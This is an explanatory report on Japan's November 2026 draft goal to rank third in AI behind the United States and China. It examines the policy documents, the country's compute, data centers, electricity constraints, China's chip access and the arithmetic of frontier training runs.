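# Japan's standing in AI compared with the United States and China, November 2026

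## The November 2026 draft goal and what it says

In November 2026, Japan's government drafted a national goal to become a leading artificial intelligence (AI) nation after the United States and China and to rely less on other countries for AI. The United States and China lead the world in AI, and their companies build most of the strongest general-purpose AI systems and own most of the computers that run them. Japan is one of several countries competing for the place behind them. It has a large industrial economy and long experience in robotics and in chipmaking materials and machines. In 2025, its parliament passed a law to promote AI.

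The goal became public on 25 November 2026, when the government presented an outline of the economic security sections of three revised national security documents to Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP). Economic security here means protecting a country's essential supplies, technologies and industries from outside pressure. The party meeting broadly approved the outline, as the news agency Jiji Press reported in *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (2026). The goal is still a draft, because a party meeting cannot adopt government policy and the revision was still pending on 9 December.

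### The three security documents

The documents are the National Security Strategy, the National Defense Strategy and the Defense Buildup Program. Fumio Kishida's cabinet approved the current versions of all three on 16 December 2022. The government describes the National Security Strategy as the highest-ranking policy document on Japan's security, in a passage of the 2022 text quoted in *国家安全保障における「経済安全保障」の今後の方向性* (National Security Secretariat, 内閣官房国家安全保障局, 2026).

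The other two are more narrowly military. *日本拟年内修订“安保三文件”* (Li (李), 2026) carries a summary by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV. The National Defense Strategy replaced a series of defense guidelines going back to 1976 and introduced a "counterstrike capability", meaning the ability to hit enemy missile bases. The Defense Buildup Program fixes the size and equipment of the forces, and its 2022 version set a target for defense spending of 2% of GDP by fiscal 2027.

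Takaichi's government is replacing all three, years ahead of schedule. *Japan's national security*, from the Washington research institute Brookings, attributes the hurry to the steady worsening of Japan's security environment since 2022. Sahashi (2026), in *The Two Logics Driving Japan's Security Policy*, argues more specifically that Japan wants to keep the United States engaged in the region and to fill the gaps when American attention goes elsewhere, as it did during the Iran war. On this reading, Japan seeks autonomy to strengthen the alliance, not to leave it. Sahashi is writing about satellites, cyber defense and missiles, not AI, but the point probably applies there too. It affects how to read "less reliance on other countries", because Japanese users of advanced AI today mostly rely on American companies.

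Approval runs through several bodies:

- The LDP adopted its own proposals on 9 June 2026. Its coalition partner, Nippon Ishin, followed on 17 June with Nippon Ishin's (日本維新の会) *「危機の30年」時代の国家安全保障戦略* (2026).
- A government panel of outside experts, under the former ambassador to Washington Kenichiro Sasae, has met since the spring. According to CCTV, the government planned to convene it in the week of 7 December to complete its report.
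- The two ruling parties have to agree. Phoenix (凤凰网), in *日本计划修改《国家安全保障战略》 框架方案曝光六大变化* (2026), names nuclear submarines, Japan's ban on nuclear weapons and the size of the defense budget as the subjects they were to discuss.
- The cabinet then takes the formal decision. CCTV gives 18 December as the government's target date.

None of the disputes between the parties concerns AI, so the AI passages will probably survive more or less as drafted.

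### What the outline contains

Jiji Press gives the goal in English as becoming "a leading artificial intelligence nation after the United States and China". The wording in the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* is more specific. According to its article, which Sina Finance (新浪财经) carried on 26 November as *日本政府称要在AI领域确立“仅次于美国和中国的地位”* (2026), Japan wants to establish "a position second only to the United States and China" in AI and seeks a leading role in the Indo-Pacific. The quotation marks are the newspaper's, which suggests that the phrase is a translation of the draft's own words. The article does not specify whether the leading role would be in AI or broader.

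The word "third" comes from the press. Utusan Malaysia's *Jepun sasar muncul kuasa besar AI global selepas AS dan China* (2026), for instance, explicitly describes Japan as aiming for third place. The *Global Times* wording implies the same if countries are ranked in a single list without ties. The Jiji wording is looser, since Japan could share a second tier with Britain or South Korea and still meet the goal.

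The difference matters more because the government has not said how it will measure success. Neither Jiji Press nor the *Global Times* reports any indicator, deadline or budget for the goal. Third place could be judged by the strength of a country's best domestic model, the number of AI chips in the country or the share of its factories that use AI, and Japan's rank could differ a good deal between these measures.

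The rest of the outline starts from the premise that diplomacy and defense will depend on economic and technological strength. According to Jiji Press, the government intends to reduce Japan's reliance on other countries for AI and to invest intensively in automated driving and physical AI (AI that perceives and acts in the physical world, as in robots). It also wants a technological advantage that makes Japan indispensable to other countries.

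The daily *Sankei Shimbun* reported details a day or so earlier, evidently from the same text, since its report also includes the premise about diplomacy and defense. Hung (洪) (2026) summarized the report in *借鑒烏克蘭 日本安保三文書修訂將強調基礎建設「韌性」* for the Taiwanese site Newtalk. According to that summary, the draft uses the term "AI sovereignty" to mean using AI without depending excessively on other countries. The National Security Secretariat, which coordinates security policy for the prime minister, would lead efforts to bring AI into full use across the ministries that deal with security. The draft also covers protecting data centers and sensitive data.

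Much of the *Sankei* account is not about AI. The drafters learned from Ukraine that a country at war must restore roads and power stations quickly, and from China's export controls on rare earths that Japan needs alternative suppliers. Their answer to the supply problem is "collective resilience", meaning supply chains shared with friendly countries. The documents therefore treat AI as another supply that someone else could cut off, though the draft refers only to "other countries" when discussing AI, whereas the worry over minerals is China.

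The Defense Ministry published an AI vision in the same week. The Straits Times' *Japan Defence Ministry’s new AI vision vows more use, stresses human role* (2026) lists radar and satellite analysis, cyber defense and logistics among the planned uses. The ministry wants systems that work with those of its allies, but also wants to avoid depending on a single vendor. A separate defense industry strategy lists AI among its investment priorities, along with drones, space and cyber, according to a Kyodo News report relayed via CCTV in Zhejiang Online's (浙江在线) *日本推动修订“安保三文件” 日媒披露“防卫产业基础战略”部分内容* (2026).

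On funding, the closest development is a possible accounting change. Jiji Press reported on 9 December, in *Japan to Add AI, Space to Defense-Related Spending* (2026), that the government was considering whether to count AI and space expenses as defense-related. The Trump administration has been urging allies to raise defense budgets to 3.5% of GDP, and the apparent aim is to raise Japan's ratio. Reclassifying existing AI spending would do so without increasing the amount Japan spends on AI.

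### From the 2025 AI law to the outline

Japan already had an AI goal before this draft. The AI law of May 2025 requires the government to draw up an AI Basic Plan, and the government adopted the first one in December 2025. The plan's slogan, in the Cabinet Office (内閣府) draft *人工知能基本計画（案）*, is to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI.

In the same text, the government writes that people in Japan do not actively use AI in daily life and work. It also says the country has fallen behind both the major powers and countries with smaller economies in AI development and investment, and that the gap becomes more obvious each year. The government still sees an opportunity, because it believes the market has begun to reward specialized applications that create concrete value more than the scale of investment in general models. It argues that a country with Japan's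 range of industries can compete in such applications using good data from factories, hospitals and laboratories.

Almost everything in the November outline is already in this plan. In the plan, the government says it wants to be able to develop AI at home and run it autonomously, names automated driving and robots as fields where Japan can win, and uses the pair "autonomy and indispensability". The pair predates the plan, and the economy ministry's (経済産業省) *経済安全保障に関する産業・技術基盤強化の検討状況と今後の方向性* (2025) traces it to a 2020 LDP proposal. Autonomy there means strengthening the foundations of national life and avoiding excessive dependence on others. Indispensability means widening the fields in which the rest of the world cannot do without Japan.

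The plan was expected to be revised every year, but a new draft was out by June 2026, about six months after the first version. Advanced models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos had raised the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks, and the draft emphasizes cooperation with foreign agencies and AI developers, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*. In the spring, the LDP (自由民主党) had proposed its own new national goal in *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026), which was to turn Japan into an "AI-driven state". One section of the paper is headed "From 'sovereign AI' to 'AI sovereignty'".

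In August the expert panel took up economic security. The Cabinet Secretariat's (内閣官房) *総合的な国力から安全保障を考える有識者会議（第３回）議事要旨* (2026) records that some members wanted a state that would not collapse under outside pressure. By 11 November the government was presenting technological change, including AI, as one of six transformations in Japan's security environment.

One addition in the outline is a goal for Japan's rank, behind only the United States and China. Making Japan an easy place to develop AI depends mostly on rules, data and infrastructure, which the government can influence directly. Japan's rank depends just as much on what Britain, South Korea, France and others do, so Japan could carry out every measure in its Basic Plan and still slip. The goal is also in some tension with the plan's reasoning. If Japan's best chance lies in specialized applications, an overall ranking that gives most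 weight to large general models will tend not to reflect its successes.

The draft also raises the status of AI. The 2022 strategy treated economic security policy as one of several ways of reaching security objectives. According to the *Sankei*, the new draft makes it the foundation of national security, and AI moves up with it, from a technology plan into the country's top security document. This gives ministries a stronger argument when they ask for money, but it does not yet provide any funding.

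Reactions have mostly ignored the AI goal. In June, *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, attacked the LDP's proposals as highly aggressive in *Japan's security document revisions signal accelerated military expansion* (2026), but it objected to defense spending, arms exports and offensive weapons. The *Global Times* reported the AI goal in a single sentence, without comment.

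The sharpest criticism in Japan comes from Akahata (しんぶん赤旗), the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper. Its editorial *主張/安保３文書の改定/膨大な負担増強いる自民提言* (2026) is about the burden of military spending on households. Akahata's *安保３文書 概要判明/敵基地攻撃能力 質・量で強化/「智能化戦争」 ＡＩ用い推進* (2026), published two weeks before the outline appeared, does mention AI, as part of a government plan to promote "intelligentized warfare" with AI and unmanned weapons. The objection there is to what the military would do with AI. The critics have not addressed whether third place is realistic or worth the cost.

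### How a model is trained and run

Judging whether the goal is realistic requires a basic understanding of how AI systems are built. The kind of model behind today's chatbots consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed procedure for multiplying and adding them. To find good values for the parameters, a computer runs the model on a stretch of text to predict the next token (a word or part of one), compares the prediction with the real text, and slightly adjusts the parameters in the direction that would have improved it. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers and on tasks whose results they can check, such as programming.

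All of this is arithmetic, and the unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. A common rule of thumb for training is six FLOP per parameter per token. Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text:

$$6 \times 10^{11} \times 10^{13} = 6 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

An AI chip, a processor built for this kind of calculation, might perform $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second. At that rate, one chip would need about 475 years to complete the training run in this example, while ten thousand chips wired together in one data center would need 17 days. The largest training runs are much bigger.

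Running the finished model takes less arithmetic per token than training did, roughly two FLOP per parameter, because the computer no longer has to work out corrections. A 1,000-token answer from the same model takes $2 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP, or half a second on one chip. But if ten million people each ask for 100 such answers a day, the model uses as much arithmetic in 30 days as its whole training did. A country that only uses AI therefore still needs a great deal of compute (the computing power available for training or running models), whether its own or rented from abroad.

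A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose performance is at or near the best in the world at the time. Its developer usually keeps the weights (the trained parameters) private and sells access over the internet, so it can also withdraw that access. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, and the developer cannot take them back. The Cabinet Office distinguishes this from open-source software, where the program code is public and the license lets anyone change and redistribute it. A Japanese company can build on a foreign open-weight model instead of training one from scratch, and the difference matters for a country that wants to rely less on others.

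The inputs follow from the arithmetic, and the Basic Plan covers much the same ones. The first is compute, which requires chips, data centers and a steady supply of electricity. Few companies can design or make the best chips, so getting them depends on trade and diplomacy as well as price. Data determines what a model can learn. Developers everywhere get general text from much the same internet, but records from a factory or a hospital may exist nowhere else. Researchers and engineers determine how much performance a given amount of compute yields, and they can move abroad. These inputs all require money, much of which must be spent before a model earns anything.

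## Computing power, data centers and electricity

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates, largely from customs records, that about 72% of the AI compute that has come into use since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including chips China makes itself. Most public figures on national compute come directly or indirectly from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. The remaining 18% is spread across Japan, Europe, the Gulf states, Southeast Asia and the rest of the world, so Japan's share is probably a few percent at most.

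Older counts gave similar results. In May 2025 the United States had about three quarters of the performance of the world's large AI clusters (groups of chips wired together to work on one job) and China had 15%. Japan, like Germany and France, played only a marginal role, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's database covered only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), who used similar data, treat the Chinese figures as a lower bound.

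The Ghana Report's *Forget GDP. Meet GDI* is the only available source for the ranking below the United States and China. It gives a secondhand summary of Epoch's 2025 estimates, placing the European Union third, followed by Norway and Japan. Norway has only about as many people as Hokkaido, so if it can rank ahead of Japan, the amounts of computing power outside the United States and China must be small enough for one or two large data centers to change the order.

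### Chips, FLOP per second and megawatts

Chip counts are the simplest measure of compute, but they work poorly because chips differ too much between generations. SoftBank, the telecom company behind Japan's best-documented AI clusters, added more than 4,000 Nvidia Hopper chips in 2024 and gained 4.0 exaflops (an exaflops is $10^{18}$ FLOP per second). A similar number of chips from the next generation, Blackwell, added 9.0 exaflops in 2025.

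Epoch AI converts chips into H100-equivalents. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines one unit as the peak performance of a single Nvidia H100. The H100, a Hopper chip, can perform about $10^{15}$ FLOP per second, and a Blackwell chip counts as roughly 2.3 to 2.5 H100s.

FLOP per second is also ambiguous, because a chip works faster with shorter, less exact numbers. AI training mostly uses numbers of 16 bits or fewer. China's "Eastern Data, Western Computing" project, which moves data centers toward the country's western provinces, aimed for a national capacity of 300 exaflops in 32-bit arithmetic in 2025, according to *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025). That figure can't be usefully compared with SoftBank's exaflops. The number of data centers is an even worse measure of a country's AI compute, because it includes buildings full of ordinary web servers, which add nothing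 to that compute. The United States hosts 5,427 data centers, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

Megawatts (MW) measure how much power a site can draw, which outsiders can estimate from satellite images of its cooling equipment. Epoch AI usually quotes IT power, the capacity for computing hardware alone. To get the whole facility's power, it multiplies by about 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and by 1.4 for most others, mainly to account for cooling. About 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, according to Epoch's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

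Estimates of a data center's computing power depend on which chips it contains as well as how much electricity it uses. On 6 November, Epoch AI cut its estimate for a Huawei site in Wuhu from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents because it had revised its estimate of the mix of chips there. Its power estimate barely changed, according to *AI data centers updates*.

### Where chips are, who owns them and who uses them

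A chip, its owner and its user can be in three different countries. Epoch AI's customs-based shares measure where chips are located. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

Most developers of frontier models do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's largest site, in Abilene, Texas, belongs to Oracle. Epoch AI also estimates that the leading developers probably use less than half of all AI compute, and that the rest serves advertising systems, cloud customers and smaller companies.

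Japan's total computing power depends a good deal on whether chips are counted by location, owner or user. A chip in an Amazon data center near Tokyo counts toward Japan by location and toward the United States by owner. A Japanese carmaker that rents chips in Oregon adds nothing to Japan's total by either of those measures, though it may be getting all the compute it needs.

In July 2026 SoftBank Group and its telecom arm set up a joint venture, SB Neo, to rent out AI compute in the United States, where the group is working to secure 10 gigawatts (GW) of power. SoftBank Group said it would also build gigawatt-scale data centers in Japan "as soon as preparations are in place". If both plans go ahead, with the United States first, the compute owned by Japanese companies will grow much faster than the compute located in Japan.

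The draft goal does not specify which of these is meant. If a government worries about being cut off, ownership and location together matter most, because Japanese authorities can protect a machine that a Japanese company runs in Japan. Rented capacity abroad works nearly as well for spreading AI through the economy.

### Japan's main systems

SoftBank started with more than 2,000 Nvidia Ampere chips in September 2023 and reached 4.7 exaflops with Hopper chips a year later. The economy ministry certified the project under its program to secure essential supplies, according to SoftBank (2025). In July 2025, SoftBank added a Blackwell cluster that brought the total to more than 10,000 chips and 13.7 exaflops, the company announced that month (2025).

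That cluster, which the company calls CHIE-4, ranked first in Japan and fifth in the world in November 2025 on HPL-MxP, a benchmark of AI computing performance, according to SoftBank (2025). The ranking overstates its global standing because it covers only machines whose owners submit results, and the largest AI companies mostly do not. CHIE-4 is equivalent to about 9,000 H100s, while the largest American site had already reached 300,000 in June 2025.

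In December 2025 SoftBank added 1,224 Blackwell chips in GB200 NVL72 racks, a newer type that connects 72 chips closely enough for them to work almost as one. SoftBank designed the system to grow to more than 4,000 chips (SoftBank, 2025). Its AI subsidiary, SB Intuitions, trains Japanese-language models there. SB Intuitions' *SoftBank Corp. Launches AI Computing Platform Powered by NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* (2025) gives the system's performance as 10.6 exaflops. That number must describe the expanded system, because 1,224 such chips can deliver only about 3 exaflops.

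| System | Operator | Chips | Peak performance | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cluster | SoftBank | 2,000+ Nvidia Ampere | 0.7 exaflops | September 2023 |
| Second cluster | SoftBank | 4,000+ Nvidia Hopper | 4.0 exaflops | October 2024 |
| ABCI 3.0 | AIST (public) | 6,128 Nvidia H200 | about 6 exaflops | January 2025 |
| CHIE-4 | SoftBank | 4,000+ Nvidia Blackwell | 9.0 exaflops | July 2025 |
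| GB200 platform | SoftBank | 1,224 Nvidia Blackwell, later 4,000+ | about 3 exaflops, later 10.6 | December 2025 |
| Osaka Sakai | KDDI | Nvidia GB200 racks | not published | planned for early 2026 |
| Noetra | SoftBank-led group | 27,500+ Nvidia Rubin | see below | planned |

ABCI is the main public system for AI research. The National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) runs it, and universities, companies and government laboratories share its computing time. Sakura Internet, an Osaka cloud company, rents out Nvidia chips by the hour and planned to have about 10,000 of them by the end of 2027. The mobile carrier KDDI chose Nvidia GB200 racks for a data center in Sakai, near Osaka, according to the cloud vendor Spheron.

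Fugaku, which the research institute Riken operates in Kobe, was the world's fastest supercomputer in 2020 and 2021. Its general-purpose processors work well for weather and drug simulations but are inefficient for training large models. Riken is developing a successor with Fujitsu and Nvidia that is designed to combine Fujitsu processors with Nvidia AI chips and should start operating around 2030. In the draft AI Basic Plan, the government commits to this project and to a "strategic" increase in shared computing resources, but does not say how large either will be.

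These operators publish little about their electricity use. Epoch's figures for recent American sites work out to about 2.2 kilowatts (kW) of IT power per latest Blackwell chip, including servers and networks. At that rate, CHIE-4 needs about 9 MW, and all of SoftBank's clusters together probably need less than 25 MW.

Only one project is on a much larger scale: Noetra, a domestic AI venture led by SoftBank, with money from 44 companies and government backing. It plans to install more than 27,500 of Nvidia's next-generation Rubin chips, according to a Bloomberg report in 東洋経済オンライン, *〈44社が出資〉国産AI開発のソフトバンク連合｢ノエトラ｣､エヌビディアの次世代GPUを導入して大型データセンター建設* (2026). Epoch's projection for a site in Iowa implies that one Rubin chip has the computing power of almost nine H100s, which would give Noetra around 240,000 H100-equivalents. The conversion probably reflects low-precision arithmetic, where new chips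 improve the most, so it may overstate the cluster's computing power by a factor of two. Even then, Noetra would have more than ten times the computing power of CHIE-4.

### The largest sites compared

SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, is the largest AI data center in the world. By the end of November 2026, Epoch AI estimated its IT power at 1,246 MW and its compute at the equivalent of 1.475 million H100 chips, about 160 times the compute of CHIE-4. Earlier that month, Epoch AI had estimated its IT power at 946 MW and ranked it behind the 1,037 MW site that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana.

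The 300 MW that Epoch added to its estimate in one month equals all the capacity SoftBank has firmly planned for its largest Japanese site, in Tomakomai, Hokkaido. The first phase there is 50 MW and was due in 2026, and a later expansion would take the site past 300 MW and possibly to 1 GW. Data Center Map's *Softbank Hokkaido* lists the site as still under construction. Data Center Map's *SoftBank Sakai* lists a second site, of more than 150 MW, at the planning stage on the grounds of a former Sharp display factory in Sakai.

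Data centers in development in Japan total about 2.1 GW, according to Introl's *Japan's $135B AI Revolution*. Introl sells data center services, so it has a commercial interest in high estimates. Even if the figure is right, it is slightly less than the 2.26 GW of IT power Microsoft plans for one campus in Wisconsin by 2028.

According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that pace continued, the record would rise about 35-fold during a Japanese project that took three years from decision to opening. The pace probably cannot hold for long because of the electricity required, but Japan's planners cannot count on a slowdown.

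### American capacity in Japan

American cloud companies have been building in Japan for years, but it is hard to say how much of the country's AI compute is theirs because they announce spending rather than chip counts. According to Introl's *Japan's $28 Billion AI Data Center Boom Collides with 10-Year Power Wait*, Oracle has pledged $8 billion for its Japanese cloud and AI infrastructure and Microsoft $2.9 billion, while Amazon opened three zones with AI chips in late 2024. Introl dates Microsoft's pledge to January 2025, but MarketsandMarkets' *Japan AI Chip Market* dates it to April 2024, so adding up announcements from different sources risks counting it twice.

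Based on Epoch's figures, recent American data centers cost about $84,000 in capital per Blackwell chip. At that price, the $10.9 billion from Oracle and Microsoft would pay for about 130,000 chips. Much of the money surely goes to ordinary cloud servers, and some will be spread over many years. But if only a tenth went into AI hardware of this kind, the two companies would have about 13,000 Blackwell chips in Japan, more than SoftBank had announced across all chip generations by the end of 2025.

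Stanford HAI reports that global capacity had reached 17.1 million H100-equivalents. SoftBank's clusters and ABCI together have about 23,000, or about 0.1% of that total. Either Japan's share of the world's AI compute is well under 1%, or most of the AI compute in Japan belongs to someone other than its two best-known domestic operators, most likely American companies.

Foreign companies own the buildings too. The largest project in Japan, a campus in Tsukuba that could reach 1 GW, belongs to the Australian company Goodman. AirTrunk, owned by the American investment firm Blackstone, has a 300 MW project in Inzai, near Tokyo, according to Blackridge Research's *Top 5 Largest Data Center Projects in Japan* (2026). Such landlords typically lease space and power to cloud companies, so their tenants' figures will include the same capacity.

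In other cases, only the software is foreign. SoftBank offers a cloud in its own data centers in eastern Japan to Japanese companies and local governments that want to keep control of their data. SoftBank (2026) announced in April that the service runs on Oracle Alloy, which lets other companies operate Oracle's cloud under their own name. SoftBank maintains the machines but depends on Oracle for updates.

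### How China gets its chips

China's compute is limited mainly by American policy. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, as Tavenner recounts in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026). The rules change often, and Dutch and Chinese restrictions complicate them, according to Kazamuki Markets' *How chip export controls travel through the semiconductor supply chain* (2026). Chinese companies can still get compute in four ways: smuggling chips, importing them under license, renting them abroad and buying Chinese ones.

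Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, about a third of all the compute in the country, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Tavenner cites another estimate of more than 450,000 chips for 2024 and 2025. Part of the evidence is that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in those two years, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz finds that the gap is consistent with over $3 billion of smuggled chips. It isn't proof, since customs offices often classify the same goods differently.

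In late 2026, the Chinese government was the obstacle to importing Nvidia's H200, a chip slightly newer than the H100. Crawford, citing Reuters, reports in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (2026) that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong and that Beijing had let some in but had not approved large-scale imports. Because an H200 performs about as many operations per second as an H100, the stockpile would increase China's compute by perhaps a third, based on Epoch's numbers.

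Beijing may be holding back Nvidia's H200 chips to protect demand for Chinese ones, a policy that could deprive China of a lot of computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029, and uses the figure to argue against such sales.

Renting chips abroad avoided the export controls because the chips never entered China. A Chinese developer could train a model in a Malaysian data center, for example, and download only the result. The US Commerce Department moved to close this route in the summer of 2026. AsiaAI.FYI's *U.S. Cloud Export Controls* (2026) predicted that the change would push Chinese developers toward Huawei's chips.

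The resulting rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires a license for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. A Japanese operator that rented out many chips to Chinese customers would presumably need a license, so the rule could slightly weaken the business case for new data centers in Japan. It could also free some capacity for Japanese users.

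Chinese-made chips cannot fill the gap yet. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the largest Chinese maker, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that the figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 without foreign memory. Huawei has less high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside an AI chip, and its chips are less powerful. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have about 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2028 and to get about 9 times as much compute from each gigabyte, which together amount to about 100 times as much compute.

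Chinese chips are even less attractive because their software is buggy and poorly documented. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* argues that Chinese developers will therefore probably keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. But they can train models without Western chips. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines.

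Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 81,000 H100-equivalents, 170 MW of IT power and a capital cost of $6.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. A Meta site in the United States with 147,000 H100-equivalents needs 129 MW and cost $4.9 billion. Per unit of compute, the Huawei site needs about 2.4 times as much power and has about 2.4 times the capital cost. China can meet the extra power demand because it builds power stations quickly. Even so, the Horinger site has about nine times the compute of CHIE-4.

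Japan can buy Nvidia's best chips without such obstacles. Its small share of the world's compute is therefore due to low orders from its companies and government so far, and to long waits for electricity at new data centers.

### Electricity in Japan

In the Tokyo area, a new data center can wait as long as ten years for a grid connection, according to the blog of Introl, a vendor, though that figure probably describes the worst locations. Blockport's *Japan Scrambles to Grow AI Data Centers Amid Power Crunch* (2026) reports that executives at a 2026 technology conference in Tokyo also said regulation, limited supply and competition with households for power were slowing construction.

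Most of the delay comes from connecting data centers to the grid. A large data center draws as much power as a small city, at one site and around the clock. The grid company has to check whether its lines and substations can carry the load, and often has to build new ones. It studies applications roughly in the order they arrive, so developers may apply for several sites at once, which lengthens the queue for everyone.

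Japan's geography also makes it harder to supply data centers with electricity. Eastern Japan's grid runs at 50 hertz and western Japan's at 60, with limited capacity to convert between them. The link between Hokkaido and the main island is also weak, so spare wind power in Hokkaido or solar power in Kyushu cannot easily reach Tokyo.

Power is also expensive, because Japan imports most of its fuel. Industrial customers pay very roughly 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with about 8 cents in the United States. For AI, the extra expense is small compared with the cost of the hardware. A Blackwell chip with its share of servers and cooling draws about 3.1 kW, or 27,000 kilowatt-hours a year running constantly at full power. That costs about $4,000 a year at 15 cents and $2,200 at 8 cents. The yearly difference is about 2% of the $84,000 that the chip and its surroundings cost to build.

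Waiting for a grid connection costs a company more than expensive electricity does. If chips deliver twice the performance for the money after two or three years, a company that buys hardware and then waits that long to connect loses around half of its investment. To avoid this, companies build where they can connect sooner, which is often abroad. Faster connections would therefore help Japan much more than cheaper electricity would.

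The government wants to locate data centers where electricity is available, since laying optical fiber is cheaper and quicker than building high-voltage lines. It calls the joint planning of power and data networks "watt-bit" coordination. In the draft AI Basic Plan, it promises to steer data centers to suitable parts of the country, partly through special regions under its green transformation program, and to review its electricity demand forecasts regularly. The plan sets no targets for megawatts or waiting times.

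Many companies still want to be near Tokyo and Osaka, partly because of latency, the delay before an answer arrives. Distance adds little to that delay, since a signal from Hokkaido reaches Tokyo through fiber in about a hundredth of a second. Rocky Lee of the Taiwanese company Zettabyte told the Tokyo conference that no customer wants to wait 40 seconds for an AI's reply, but a wait that long comes from slow or overloaded chips. Trading systems and self-driving vehicles may need computers close by, but training does not, and neither do most chatbots or agents that work for minutes at a time.

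Twelve organizations, including SoftBank, the University of Tokyo, Tokyo Electric Power and Fujitsu, began a trial in August 2026 to test how to shift computing jobs between data centers in different regions, according to クラウド Watch's *AI時代のデータセンター地域分散を実現へ、IT、電気、大学など12組織が共同実証* (2026). If the method works, a job could run in Kyushu on a sunny afternoon and in Hokkaido on a windy night. It suits many small jobs better than a single large training run, which needs thousands of chips in one place for months.

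### A frontier training run on Japanese hardware

A rule of thumb for training, six FLOP per parameter per token, can be used to estimate what models Japan could train on its existing clusters. Many recent models activate only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count. The rule excludes later training on tasks with checkable results, which can also take a great deal of compute.

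Take a run of $10^{27}$ FLOP, about 170 times the size of the run for the 100-billion-parameter model described earlier. The time it takes is the compute divided by the number of chips, their peak speed and the share of that speed that the software achieves in practice, for which 40% is a fair assumption. With 10,000 Blackwell chips at $2.5 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP per second each:

$$\frac{10^{27}}{10^{4} \times 2.5 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4} = 10^{8}\ \text{seconds} \approx 1{,}160\ \text{days}$$

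With 100,000 chips it would take 116 days. Real systems compare as follows, at the same 40%:

| System | H100-equivalents | Time for $10^{27}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| CHIE-4 | about 9,000 | 8.8 years |
| All SoftBank clusters, December 2025 | about 17,000 | 4.7 years |
| Huawei Horinger | 81,000 | about a year |
| Noetra, as planned | up to 240,000 | 4 months or more |
| Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 20 days |

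The second row is generous to SoftBank, because it treats separate clusters of different generations as one machine.

By late 2026, $10^{27}$ FLOP is probably relatively small for a frontier training run. Leading developers rarely publish how much compute they use, but the size of their data centers limits how much they could use. A developer that gave all of Colossus 2 to one run for 100 days would use about $5 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP. The same run would take about 45 years on CHIE-4 and at least 20 months on Noetra. Epoch AI projects that the largest run could use 2.5 million H100-equivalents by around the end of 2027, or nearly $9 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP over 100 days.

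To finish the smaller run in 116 days, Japan would need 100,000 Blackwell chips in one place. At the American rates above, they would cost about $8.4 billion and need 220 MW of IT power, or about 310 MW with cooling. That equals the full capacity planned for SoftBank's Tomakomai site after its expansion, and is six times the capacity of its first phase. The electricity for the run would cost up to $130 million at Japanese prices, or 1.5% of the capital cost.

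Much of what Japan wants to do needs far less computing power. CHIE-4 could train the 100-billion-parameter model in 19 days. Compute also matters less for some purposes than it used to. Stanford HAI found that OLMo 3.1 Think, an American open model with nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4, matches it on several benchmarks because its developers chose their training data carefully. A Japanese company with good factory data can probably build a specialized model on hardware already in the country.

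The United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute of frontier models in Epoch's database, according to a chart by Poleg with data up to August 2026. Noetra is the first announced Japanese project that could train a model on the scale of $10^{27}$ FLOP in a reasonable time, if it gets its chips and electricity on schedule.

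## Frontier models and Japan's domestic models

In late 2026, the best Chinese AI models were about half a year behind the best American ones, and the best Japanese models were probably more than two years behind. Independent testers have measured the gap between Chinese and American models several times. The estimate for Japan is rough because Japanese models rarely appear in international comparisons.

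### American and Chinese scores

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 37 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale. Epoch AI estimates a capability $C$ for each model, and for each benchmark a difficulty $D$ and a slope $\alpha$, which describes how steeply scores rise with capability. A model's expected score on a benchmark is then

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}$$

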